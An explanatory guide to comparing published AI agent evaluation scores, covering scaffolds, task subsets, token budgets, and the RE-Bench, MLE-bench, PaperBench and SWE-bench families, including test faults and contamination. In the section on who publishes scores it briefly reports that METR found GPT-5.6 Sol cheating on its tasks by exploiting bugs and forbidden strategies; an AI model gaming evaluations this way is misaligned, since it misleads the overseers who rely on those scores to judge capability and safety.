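# Comparing Published Scores from AI Autonomy Evaluations

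## What an agent score reports, and who publishes one

An AI agent is a language model combined with software, called a scaffold, that lets it use tools and act over many steps. On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. The scaffold finds requests in the model's output to open a file, run a command or search the web, carries them out, and feeds the results back to the model for its next step. This loop continues until the model stops or reaches a limit. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are scaffolds that turn a model into a coding agent.

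Autonomy evaluations measure how much work an AI agent does without help. Most of the tasks come from software engineering and AI research, and the published result is usually one number per model.

### From one task to one number

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide for engineers, gives a small example. A program has a security hole that lets in anyone who leaves the password field empty. The task consists of the program's code, a written instruction to fix the hole, and a rule for deciding whether the fix worked. A separate piece of software, the evaluation harness, sets up a computer environment with the code in it and starts the agent. The agent reads the login files, edits them, runs some tests, perhaps edits again, and stops. Then the harness runs its own tests, one with an empty password and one with no password value. If the program rejects both, the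 attempt passes. Coding evaluations mostly rely on tests like these, but an evaluator can add other checks, such as having a second language model grade the quality of the code against a list of criteria.

The harness usually checks the state in which the agent left the computer, regardless of what the agent wrote about its work. Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent that ends by saying it has reserved a flight. The attempt succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database.

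A model's output varies from run to run, so an agent that fixes the login page once may fail on the next try. Evaluators therefore have the agent attempt each task several times and average the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a score from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a task suite (a fixed, versioned collection of tasks) with 66 tasks that an agent does by typing commands. Fable 5.1 attempted each task 15 times, and its score of 55.8% is the share of those 990 attempts that succeeded.

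An average like this doesn't show how consistently the agent solves each task. An agent could reach 55.8% by solving a little over half of the tasks every time and the rest never, or by having roughly even odds on all of them. Real agents fall somewhere in between. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, describes how an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

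Some scores are not success rates. A task may give partial credit. For example, an agent that has to speed up the training of a small language model may be scored on the share of the original training time it saves. METR's headline figure is the time horizon, which is the task length, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an agent has a 50% chance of success. METR estimates it by fitting a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from task length. A two-hour time horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works.

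Whatever its form, the number belongs to a model and a scaffold working together. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, point out that readers take the same figure for three different things: a property of the model, a sign of the field's progress on a benchmark, or a property of the whole agent. They accept only the last reading as well defined. (Their word for the scaffold is "harness", which is common and confusing, since the software that scores the tasks goes by nearly the same name.)

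### Who publishes scores, and why

Developers publish scores in system cards. A system card comes out with a new model and covers its capabilities, the safety tests the developer ran and the safeguards it added. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, which runs to more than 200 pages, includes a table comparing the company's models with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic takes most figures for competitors from their own publications or from public leaderboards, so two numbers in the same row may come from different experiments.

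Governments also test models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, exists to give governments their own scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on two years of work with more than 30 systems and states that it is not meant to compare particular models or developers.

METR publishes time horizons for some models that are already public. It warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models; at the last listed update, in May 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had no entry. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected so much cheating (attempts to pass by exploiting bugs or using forbidden strategies) that it did not consider the resulting time horizon robust.

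Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a capability index that fits a single scale to scores from many benchmarks, so that it can rank models tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic computes its own variant from internal results and cautions that its values are not directly comparable with Epoch's, even though the two scales share a name and a method.

Much of this testing supports a safety framework, a company policy that lists dangerous capabilities in advance and the precautions the company would take if a model had them. A capability threshold is the point at which those precautions start. Under its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, OpenAI grades models against levels called High and Critical in areas that include AI self-improvement. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research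 if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress.

No benchmark measures either of those conditions directly, so companies use scores as evidence and have to decide how much a given score proves. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" on some of its tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 78.05% on a set of 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments, which is below the indicative threshold for High. Anthropic does something similar with CoBench, an internal test in which a model must find the causes of faults that the company's engineers have already diagnosed. Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

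However, scores are carrying less weight in these decisions. Recent Claude models exceeded the best human results on many of Anthropic's older automated research tasks, and the company did not run those tasks for Mythos 5.1. It gave the most weight to what its staff saw when they used the model in daily work. METR's outside assessment of the model relied largely on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and METR added three tests of its own. The two organisations reached compatible conclusions, but these do not amount to two independent measurements.

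### The choices behind a score, in the order to check them

With two reports open side by side, a reader can go down the following list.

1. Task suite and subset. Did both parties use the same suite, in the same version, and run the same tasks from it? Anthropic gave CoBench figures in a risk report in August 2026 and again in its September system card. It warned that the figures were not directly comparable, because the later set used slightly more problems.

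2. Success criterion. An attempt can pass under one rule and fail under another. In FrontierCode, a suite of 150 coding tasks, an agent fails if it changes a file outside the scope of the task, even when the change is correct. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1's score on this suite fell at the higher settings for reasoning, while its pass rate on the criteria for correctness kept rising. A reader who saw only the correctness results would draw the opposite conclusion about extra reasoning.

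3. Attempts. How many did each party make per task, and what did it do with them? Take an agent with a 75% chance of solving a task. Over three attempts it has a 98% chance of at least one success, and a 42% chance of three. Evaluators call the first kind of figure pass@k and the second pass^k, where k is the number of attempts, and average each over the tasks. Both differ from the plain 75%.

4. Token budget and reasoning effort. Tokens are the chunks of text, often shorter than a word, that a model reads and writes, and the budget caps how many an agent may use in one attempt. Reasoning effort is a setting that makes the model think more or less before it acts. In mid-2026 AISI reported that raising the caps changes an agent's measured capability, and also how fast the frontier appears to move. OpenAI responded to the same problem in its GPT-5.6 card by showing curves over reasoning effort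 in place of single scores.

5. Scaffold. Zhang and colleagues cite results for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a suite of software engineering problems. The model reached 45.9% with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code.

6. Human baseline. This is the performance, measured or estimated, of stated people on the same tasks. For most of its tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes an average of the successful times. AISI sorted its software tasks by experts' estimates of how long they would take. A "one-hour task" may therefore be a different thing in each place.

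7. Statistical treatment. How large a gap could chance produce? Anthropic measured Claude Opus 5 at 52.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and the public leaderboard has it at 51.8%. The standard error of Anthropic's figure, roughly how far it would move if the company repeated the whole exercise, is about two points. The two results agree.

Tasks come first because matching every other point means little if the agents did different work. The human baseline is not needed when both parties report plain success rates and make no claim about people. If a report omits one of the other points, it is safest to treat that point as a possible difference, because defaults vary between organisations. AISI usually made ten attempts per task in its trends report, METR makes six, and Anthropic's standard is five.

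### Three comparisons

How much a mismatch matters depends on what the reader is trying to find out.

To check whether two parties agree about a model, it helps to confirm that they tested the same version with the same safeguards. Any gap between their scores then comes from the choices above or from chance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, meaning the same trained network, but their safeguards differ in strictness, and they scored 55.8% and 60.9% on the same suite. OpenAI compares new models with recent versions of its old ones, so its figure for an old model may not match the one from its launch.

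A reader may instead want to know which of two models is stronger. Only the difference between their scores matters for that comparison, so a choice that shifts both scores by the same amount doesn't affect the result.

Judging whether a model has reached a capability threshold is harder than comparing two models, because it requires an accurate absolute score. A tight budget or weak scaffold can lower the score, and there is no second model tested under the same conditions to offset the effect. A score that is too low may lead a company to conclude that it doesn't need a safeguard.

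In a hypothetical example, a developer and a government institute test models A and B on the same 100 tasks. Their methods are identical except that the developer allows ten times as many tokens.

| Who ran the test | Token budget per attempt | Model A | Model B | Lead of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 2,000,000 | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Institute | 200,000 | 48% | 38% | 10 points |

Model A leads by ten points in both rows, so the choice of budget does not change which model scores higher. The budget accounts for the whole 12-point gap between the two parties' scores for A, so the gap does not show that they disagree about the model. If the developer's framework treats 55% on this suite as a warning sign, Model A is above that threshold in the developer's test and below it in the institute's, though neither party has made an error. Which figure to use depends on the budget the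 developer had in mind when it picked 55%, and on how much a real user would be willing to spend. The worst choice is to compare A's score from the developer with B's from the institute, which turns a lead of 10 points into one of 22.

The effect of the smaller budget cancels out in this example only because it lowers both models' scores by 12 points. If B needed more tokens than A to finish the same jobs, the institute might have measured it at 30%, and A's lead would have grown to 18 points with no change in either model. Scaffolds can also affect models unevenly. Zhang and colleagues report that adding one search tool, with the rest of the setup unchanged, reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro. Testing models under identical conditions ranks them fairly under those conditions, but someone has to run both models again under others to learn whether the ranking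 holds more widely.

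## Research-engineering benchmarks and the subsets reports use

Many of the AI-research scores in safety reports have come from three public benchmarks: RE-Bench, MLE-bench and PaperBench. Developers often run only some of a benchmark's tasks, or an edited version with nearly the same name. A score labelled "RE-Bench" may cover four, five or seven tasks, and readers can't tell which from the label alone.

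### What the full benchmarks contain

METR's RE-Bench consists of seven environments, each an open-ended problem in machine learning engineering. The agent starts with a working but poor solution and improves it as much as it can before time runs out. In the Fix Embedding environment, it receives a language model whose embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, are in the wrong order. It has to recover as much of the model's original performance as possible. According to METR's documentation, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts web text, is 10.5 for the broken model and 2.8 for the official solution.

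In two of the other environments, the agent has to write a faster GPU program for computing running totals or a faster script for fine-tuning a language model. In the Scaling Law Experiment, the agent uses small training runs to predict the best settings for a large one. In Restricted Architecture MLM, it has to build a language model without using some standard mathematical operations. The last two involve turning GPT-2 into a chatbot and writing software that gets another language model to solve programming problems in Rust.

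MLE-bench, which OpenAI published in 2024, consists of 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. The agent receives the data and instructions, trains a model and submits its predictions. In one competition, it reads sentences from horror stories and predicts whether Edgar Allan Poe, H. P. Lovecraft or Mary Shelley wrote them. That competition is part of MLE-bench Lite, an official subset of 22 less complex competitions. Scores on Lite tend to be higher for that reason, so comparing a Lite score with a full-benchmark score favors the agent tested on Lite.

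PaperBench tests whether an agent can replicate published research. The agent gets one of 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), writes the code from scratch and runs the experiments (Snorkel AI, *PaperBench*, 2026). For one paper, the agent has to train GPT-2 to produce less toxic text and then examine what the training changed inside the network. Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues (2026), in *AIRS-Bench*, count 8,316 grading items across the 20 papers. A cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, grades only the code, without running it to reproduce the results. OpenAI has also reported scores on reduced sets of papers. A report of a PaperBench score therefore needs to include the number of papers and whether the agent's code had to run.

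Computing requirements differ a lot among RE-Bench, MLE-bench and PaperBench. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) lists 640GB of GPU memory for RE-Bench, equivalent to eight Nvidia H100 chips, and a running time of 8 to 32 hours. It lists 24GB for each of the other two, with 24 hours for MLE-bench and 12 for PaperBench. PaperBench still costs the most, at about $466 compared with $123 for RE-Bench.

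Secondhand descriptions like these are only a guide. Lupidi and colleagues put PaperBench among the benchmarks that allow less than an hour, which contradicts the figure of 12 hours. The relevant time limit is the one in the report that published the score, because the agent worked under that limit.

### Finding out which tasks a report ran

A report may list the tasks it ran several pages away from the headline result. In Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the summary table near the front names RE-Bench without mentioning a subset, so a reader who stopped there would assume a full run. Nine pages later, in the methods section, Google says it left out two of the seven environments, the GPT-2 chatbot and the Rust one, because they require internet access. The caption of the results chart also includes the word "subset".

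Anthropic ran four environments for its February 2025 system card on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and identifies them by their code folder names: triton_cumsum, rust_codecontests_inference, restricted_mlm and fix_embedding. Google uses the descriptive titles. METR's documentation gives both, along with a version number for each environment, so it is useful for matching two reports. It is hard to tell from the names alone that "Finetune GPT-2 for QA with RL" and "ai_rd_nanogpt_chat_rl" are the same environment.

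Matching the names shows that the two companies have three environments in common: the GPU program (triton_cumsum), Restricted Architecture MLM and Fix Embedding. Of the two, only Anthropic ran the Rust environment, and only Google ran the Scaling Law Experiment and the fine-tuning script.

METR's run logs are the best public source for results on all seven RE-Bench environments. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page collects them by model and environment, up to Claude Opus 4.6. About 3% of the model-environment pairs on the page are blank, so a few models have scores based on fewer than seven environments. METR has also used subsets, such as the five environments in its early test of OpenAI's o3 in April 2025.

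OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra reports results on MLE-Bench Revised, which has 72 problems. OpenAI kept the tasks from the original 75 that best separated models and replaced the rest with problems from 2025 and 2026, such as the Arc Institute's Virtual Cell Challenge, a competition to predict how cells respond when a gene is turned down. Because the totals are so close, readers could mistake the revised benchmark for the original with three competitions removed.

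The same card includes PostTrainBench Lite, which gives an agent five hours and one H100 to train a small open-source model to do better on a target test. It pairs three models with four tests, making 12 tasks. Lupidi and colleagues describe the full PostTrainBench as four models and five tests, which would make 20 tasks. OpenAI also halved the time limit from ten hours, so the 12 remaining tasks are harder than in the full version.

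| Report | Benchmark | What the report covered | Reason given | When the organisation dropped the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | RE-Bench | 4 of 7 environments, modified | None for the choice of four | By May 2025 |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | RE-Bench | 5 of 7 environments | Two need internet access | Still in use at that date |
| METR's run logs, collected by Stanford AIMS Lab | RE-Bench | All 7, with a few gaps | None for the gaps | Still in use for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026 |
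| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | MLE-bench | 72 problems, a mix of old and new | Some old tasks were too easy or told models apart poorly | Original replaced by the GPT-5.6 launch |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | PaperBench | Nothing | General preference for realistic, end-to-end tasks | Absent since the GPT-5.6 launch |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | PostTrainBench | 12 tasks, at half the usual time | None | Still in use |

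Anthropic soon stopped using RE-Bench. The autonomy tests listed in its card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published three months after the Claude 3.7 card, do not include it, nor do those in its 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both lists consist mostly of Anthropic's internal research tasks, plus a set of hard problems from SWE-bench Verified. Nobody outside the company can rerun the internal tasks, so the change removed one of the few ways to compare Anthropic's research scores with another organisation's.

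### The old scores

The RE-Bench figures from 2025 are now out of date. Anthropic reported an average of 0.2386 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on a scale where 0 is the solution the agent starts with and 1 is an expert's. In the Stanford AIMS Lab's collection, which records each of METR's runs as a pass or a fail, the same model passes about 3% of the time. The two figures are consistent because an agent can average a quarter of the way to an expert's result and still rarely pass.

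Pass rates in the collection also rose quickly, from 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 97% for its successor, Opus 4.6. With so little room left for improvement, pass/fail results on RE-Bench no longer distinguish the strongest models.

In November 2025 Google argued that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so a model that scores low on it is unlikely to speed up AI progress much. That is a reasonable way to rule out a danger, but it doesn't work for a model that scores high, because success at a narrow set of tasks doesn't show whether the model can do the rest of the job. A developer whose model scores 97% would need other evidence to argue either way.

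### How the choice of tasks moves an average

Suppose two agents attempted all seven RE-Bench environments under identical conditions, with the results below. The scores are invented, but the two subsets are real.

| Environment | In Google's five | In Anthropic's four | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling Law Experiment | Yes | No | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Fine-tuning script | Yes | No | 0.9 | 0.4 |
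| GPU program | Yes | Yes | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Restricted Architecture MLM | Yes | Yes | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Fix Embedding | Yes | Yes | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Rust problems | No | Yes | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-2 chatbot | No | No | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| **Average of all seven** | | | **0.50** | **0.50** |
| **Average of Google's five** | | | **0.60** | **0.50** |
| **Average of Anthropic's four** | | | **0.35** | **0.50** |

The agents tie on the full benchmark, but A leads by 0.10 on Google's five environments and B leads by 0.15 on Anthropic's four. If one company published 0.60 for Agent A and the other published 0.35, a reader might look for the cause in the scaffold or the token budget, even though the individual results are the same and only the choice of environments differs.

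Something similar happened with a real model, Gemini 3 Pro. Google found that it scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on the Scaling Law Experiment and the fine-tuning script, and about the same on the other three environments. Anthropic left out both of the environments where scores improved. If Google had used Anthropic's four, it would have seen almost no progress on three of them, and its conclusion about the new model would have depended on the Rust problems. Neither company appears to have picked its environments to get a particular result. Google chose based on internet access, which has no obvious connection to difficulty, but a choice made for that reason could still have hidden most of the improvement.

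Leaving out tasks especially affects scores on small benchmarks. One environment makes up a seventh of a full RE-Bench average and a quarter of Anthropic's. Dropping three of MLE-bench's 75 competitions at random would rarely change the score much, but dropping the 53 that aren't in Lite does, because the remaining 22 are easier as a group.

If both reports give results by task, a reader can fix the mismatch by averaging only the tasks that both parties ran. In the example, A averages 0.40 and B averages 0.57 on the three shared environments. This compares the two agents fairly on those environments but doesn't estimate their full scores. Here B has a clear lead on the shared environments even though the full scores are tied.

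If a report gives only the average for a subset of environments, a reader can still estimate limits on the average for the full set. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average of 0.2386 over four environments means its scores total about 0.95. If each of the three missing scores were between 0 and 1, the average over all seven would be between 0.14 and 0.56. The true range is wider, because an agent scores above 1 if it beats the expert and below 0 if it makes the starting solution worse. The range is too wide to resolve many disagreements, but it shows how loosely the four-environment average constrains the full average.

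Google's and Anthropic's published scores would be hard to compare even on the three environments they share, because the companies used different methods. Google gave each agent 16 two-hour attempts and kept the best score on most environments, while Anthropic reported an average. Anthropic also modified its environments and warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because of differences in infrastructure.

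Scores are even harder to compare across revisions of a benchmark, because a change of tasks often comes with other changes. For MLE-Bench Revised, OpenAI removed tasks that had become too easy, which by itself would probably lower scores. But it also changed the scoring and now lets an agent submit up to three times and see its test result each time. OpenAI says that the new version is closer to saturation, meaning that models score nearer the top of the scale. These effects can't be separated using the published description, so a trend line from an old MLE-bench score to a new one would mean very little.

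### What the newer suites test

In most of the older tasks, the agent either improves an existing solution or follows a paper that describes the method. In several newer suites, the agent must also come up with the method.

AIRS-Bench, by a group mostly at Meta, takes 20 tasks from 17 machine learning papers and provides no starting code. Each task consists of a problem, a dataset and a metric. In one, the agent gets pairs of sentences and has to build a model that predicts human ratings of how closely related they are. The best published result, from 2024, is a correlation of 0.854 with those ratings. The agent has 24 hours and a single GPU to beat it. A quarter of the tasks involve molecules and proteins, and others cover question answering, code and forecasting.

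Lupidi and colleagues found that agents beat the best published human result on four of the 20 tasks and fell short on the other 16. The models they tested included GPT-4o, o3-mini and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, all from 2024 or 2025, so the 16 failures are very weak evidence of how an agent built on GPT-6 Astra would perform.

ResearchGym tests whether an AI agent can devise a method that beats the baselines in a published paper. Garikaparthi and colleagues filtered 1,387 prominent conference papers from 2025 down to 90, then chose five by hand. For each paper, they kept the starting code, data, baseline methods and evaluation scripts, but removed the method the paper proposed. In one task, the agent has 12 hours and $10 of model use to find a better way to split materials science text into tokens.

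An agent using GPT-5 ran three times on each of five papers and beat the older methods in one of the 15 runs. In that run, on an ICML spotlight paper, it also beat the human researchers' published method. Agents using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 also succeeded occasionally but unreliably. The success rate of 1 in 15 is a rough figure because it depends on a single run and the test covered only five papers.

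ResearchGym divides its five papers into 39 sub-tasks, and the GPT-5 agent produced valid results for 26.5% of them on average. Garikaparthi and colleagues compare agents using a performance score that covers only the one sub-task per paper they marked as primary. A quoted "ResearchGym score" could therefore refer to all 39 sub-tasks or only the five primary ones.

ResearchGym is also the name of the software environment in *InnovatorBench*, a separate benchmark with 20 tasks in language-model research. These tasks include constructing training data and designing reward functions, the rules that score a model during training. They are unrelated to the five papers above.

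The newest models with published ResearchGym results are GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, and the published AIRS-Bench results cover only older models. Opus 4.5 passed 62% of its RE-Bench runs, and its successor passed 97%. Current models may similarly improve on the low scores published for the newer suites, but finding out would require new runs.

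## The SWE-bench family and what each version measures

The best-known software engineering scores come from SWE-bench, a name that now covers at least six sets of tasks. A reader needs to know which set a score refers to and, as with RE-Bench, whether the agent attempted all of that set's tasks.

### From a bug report to a task

On GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, users report problems as "issues" and programmers propose fixes as "pull requests". *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned old issues and their fixes into tasks. One task comes from an issue in Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django's login code queried the database even when there was no username to look up. The programmers fixed it with two lines that make the code stop early if the username or password is missing. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as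 it was before the fix, but not the fix or the tests.

When the agent finishes, the harness runs two groups of tests on the edited code. The fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code and passed after the human fix, so they check whether the problem is gone. The pass-to-pass tests passed before and after the fix, so they check that nothing else broke. The attempt succeeds only if every test passes. Because the tests were written alongside one particular fix, a correct solution that works differently may fail them, and a patch that the project's maintainers would turn down may pass.

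Jimenez and colleagues built the original SWE-bench tasks with automatic filters. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The filters could not check whether an issue gave enough information to write a fix that would pass the tests, and this later became the benchmark's main weakness. Low scores hid the problem at the time, when the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

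### The versions

| Version | Tasks | Where the code comes from | Who selected the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2023 | 2,294 | 12 Python projects | Academic team, with automatic filters |
| Lite, 2024 | 300 | 11 of those projects | Same team, with automatic filters |
| Verified, 2024 | 500 | The original 12 projects | 93 software developers working with OpenAI |
| Multimodal, 2024 | 517 at launch, now 480 | JavaScript projects with visual output | Academic team, partly by hand |
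| Multilingual, 2025 | 300 | 42 projects in nine languages | Its author, partly by hand |
| Pro, public set, 2025 | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Scale AI, with hired engineers |
| Pro, commercial set, 2025 | 276 | 18 startups' private code | Scale AI, with hired engineers |
| Pro, held-out set, 2025 | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Scale AI, with hired engineers |

Lite is a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, made to cost less to run. To build it, the SWE-bench team removed tasks whose fix touched more than one file, tasks with very short descriptions and tasks with images or links, then sampled from the rest. Leaving out multi-file fixes is bound to make Lite easier than the full benchmark, though the team describes it as preserving the original's range of difficulty. In August 2024, the top score was 43% on Lite and 20% on the full benchmark.

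OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company tried to remove unfair tasks. Three developers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench. They rated from 0 to 3 how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. A task was removed if any reviewer gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale, and 68.3% of the tasks failed the review. GPT-4o's score went from 16% on the original to 33.2% on Verified. Part of that rise came from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the review had removed impossible ones.

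A SWE-bench Verified score mostly measures how well a model fixes small bugs in well-known projects. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) found that Django alone supplies nearly half of the tasks. The developers who screened the tasks estimated that about 90% of them would each take an experienced engineer less than an hour.

SWE-bench Multilingual tests whether the same skills carry over to languages such as Rust, Java and C. Kabir Khandpur, who created it, left out issues that were too vague or whose tests would reject valid solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43% of the tasks, compared with 63% on SWE-bench Verified. Khandpur tested only that model and had no human ratings of difficulty, so some of the 20-point gap may come from harder tasks. The model's results varied by language, from 29% in C and C++ to 58% in Rust.

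Every task in SWE-bench Multimodal has an image or video in the issue or the tests, such as a screenshot of a badly drawn map. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) inspected the tasks by hand and removed 24 as impossible. Their test set had 517 tasks, but the SWE-bench website now lists 480.

Pro comes from a different group, at the data company Scale AI. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) aimed for larger tasks that models were less likely to have seen in training. The average fix changes 107 lines across four files. They divided the tasks into three sets: a public set and a held-back set, both built from open-source projects, and a commercial set. They chose open-source projects whose licenses require anyone who reuses the code to share their own, because they expected developers to avoid training on such code. They bought the commercial set's code from startups and keep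 it private, but publish models' scores on it. They plan to use the held-back set to check whether models have become suspiciously good at the public one.

People also rewrote SWE-bench Pro's task descriptions and added a list of requirements, so that an agent would know any function name or message that the tests expect. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4% without them.

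Most of the Pro scores that people quote are for the public set, which is easier than the commercial set. *SWE-bench Pro*, a page by the coding-tool company Morph, collects Scale's results for both. GPT-5.4 scored 59.1% on the public set and 43.4% on the commercial set, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.9% and 47.1%. GPT-5.4 is clearly ahead on the public set. Opus 4.6 leads by less than four points on the commercial set, but each score there has a margin of error of about six points, so the two models may well be equal on that set.

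### Verified scores that leave tasks out

A score on "SWE-bench Verified" may not cover all 500 tasks. Evaluators have often dropped tasks that fail for technical reasons, such as tests that need internet access or old project code that conflicts with the software it depends on. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records the totals.

| Who ran the test | Tasks used | Tasks missing | Largest possible uncertainty |
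|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for GPT-5 | 477 | 23 | 4.6 points |
| Epoch AI, in its own runs | 484 | 16 | 3.2 points |
| Anthropic, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | 11 | 2.2 points |
| Anthropic, for later models | 500 | 0 | None |

The last column is the number of missing tasks divided by 500, which is the difference in score between failing all the missing tasks and passing them all.

CodingFleet's *SWE-bench Pro Explained* lists GPT-5's published score as 74.9%, which is about 357.3 of 477 tasks (0.749 × 477). No whole number of tasks out of 477 comes to 74.9%, so OpenAI probably averaged several runs. On all 500 tasks, GPT-5 would have scored 71.5% (357.3 / 500) if it had failed all 23 missing tasks, or 76.1% (380.3 / 500) if it had passed them all.

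The true figure is probably not near either end. If GPT-5 could solve 60% of the missing tasks, for instance, its full score would be 74.2%. When Epoch AI checked the effect of its own 16 exclusions on GPT-5 mini, the score moved from 59.9% to 59.8%. At least one model had solved 11 of those 16 tasks on the official leaderboard, so most of them can be solved. However, OpenAI may have excluded different tasks.

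The missing tasks matter most when two models have close scores. A model with 75.9% on all 500 tasks might be ahead of GPT-5 or slightly behind it. By early 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%, which is higher than GPT-5's score would be even with credit for every missing task. For its later releases, Anthropic repaired the problem tasks instead of skipping them. The SWE-bench team has also repaired many of them for its own leaderboard.

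### Why OpenAI abandoned Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the tasks that models still failed had faulty tests, and models had seen some of the answers in training.

OpenAI looked for faulty tests in 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks (about 82). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the issue never mentioned. For example, the tests for a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, require a function named `get_annotation`, so an agent that solves the problem but gives the function a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features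 beyond those the issue described. One pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three separate issues, and its tests cover all three, but the agent is given a description of only one. Another 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% error rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, not to Verified as a whole, because OpenAI picked tasks that were difficult for a strong model. The 82 faulty tasks it found mean that at least 16.4% of the full 500 are faulty. The true share could be higher, since the audit skipped the other 362.

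Brand and Denain had estimated a lower error rate in June 2025. They found 85 tasks that none of the leaderboard's top five agents had solved, examined 40 of them and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave an error rate of about 6% for the benchmark. Including tasks that only one or two of the five agents had solved raised it to 10%, so they settled on a range of 5% to 10%. Epoch AI's page for the benchmark repeats this estimate but now carries the label "Flawed".

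OpenAI's other complaint was contamination, which means that a model's training data included the test material. The 12 projects and their fixes are public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django might have added such a parameter around version 4.1, and the model included one in its solution.

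OpenAI then tested whether three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized Verified tasks. It had GPT-5 prompt each model about every task, with up to 15 turns. All three models could reproduce some fixes or task descriptions almost word for word. GPT-5.2 output the two-line Django login fix when given only a task number and part of an issue's title. OpenAI published examples but no count of contaminated tasks, so it's unclear how many points contamination adds to a score.

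Anthropic has argued that memory doesn't explain its models' progress. *Section 6* and *SWE-bench*, two pages of online notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describe the company's check. A Claude model estimated the probability that each solution came from memory, based on signs such as copied code and distinctive comments. Mythos Preview's gains held up at every cut-off Anthropic used to filter out suspicious solutions. This is decent evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence against cases like `edit_only`, in which remembering a single name was enough to pass.

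Later scores suggest that passing depends on more than skill. If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% as of September 2026. That is 15 failures out of 500, so Opus 5 passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty tasks. It may have remembered some of the answers or correctly guessed what a project's programmers would have done, and some of the tasks may have been less broken than the reviewers thought. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores are close to the maximum.

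### The audits of Pro

OpenAI recommended the public set of Pro as a replacement. It had run the same contamination test on Pro and found fewer and milder cases, and no model could recite a complete fix. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported on an audit of 100 random Pro tasks. The most common fault was that the tests were too lenient. In one task, users of a forum program should be able to register without an email address, but both tests supply one, so neither checks this. In another task, the tests reject a correct solution because the original programmers accidentally reversed an "is not one of" filter and their tests require the reversed behavior.

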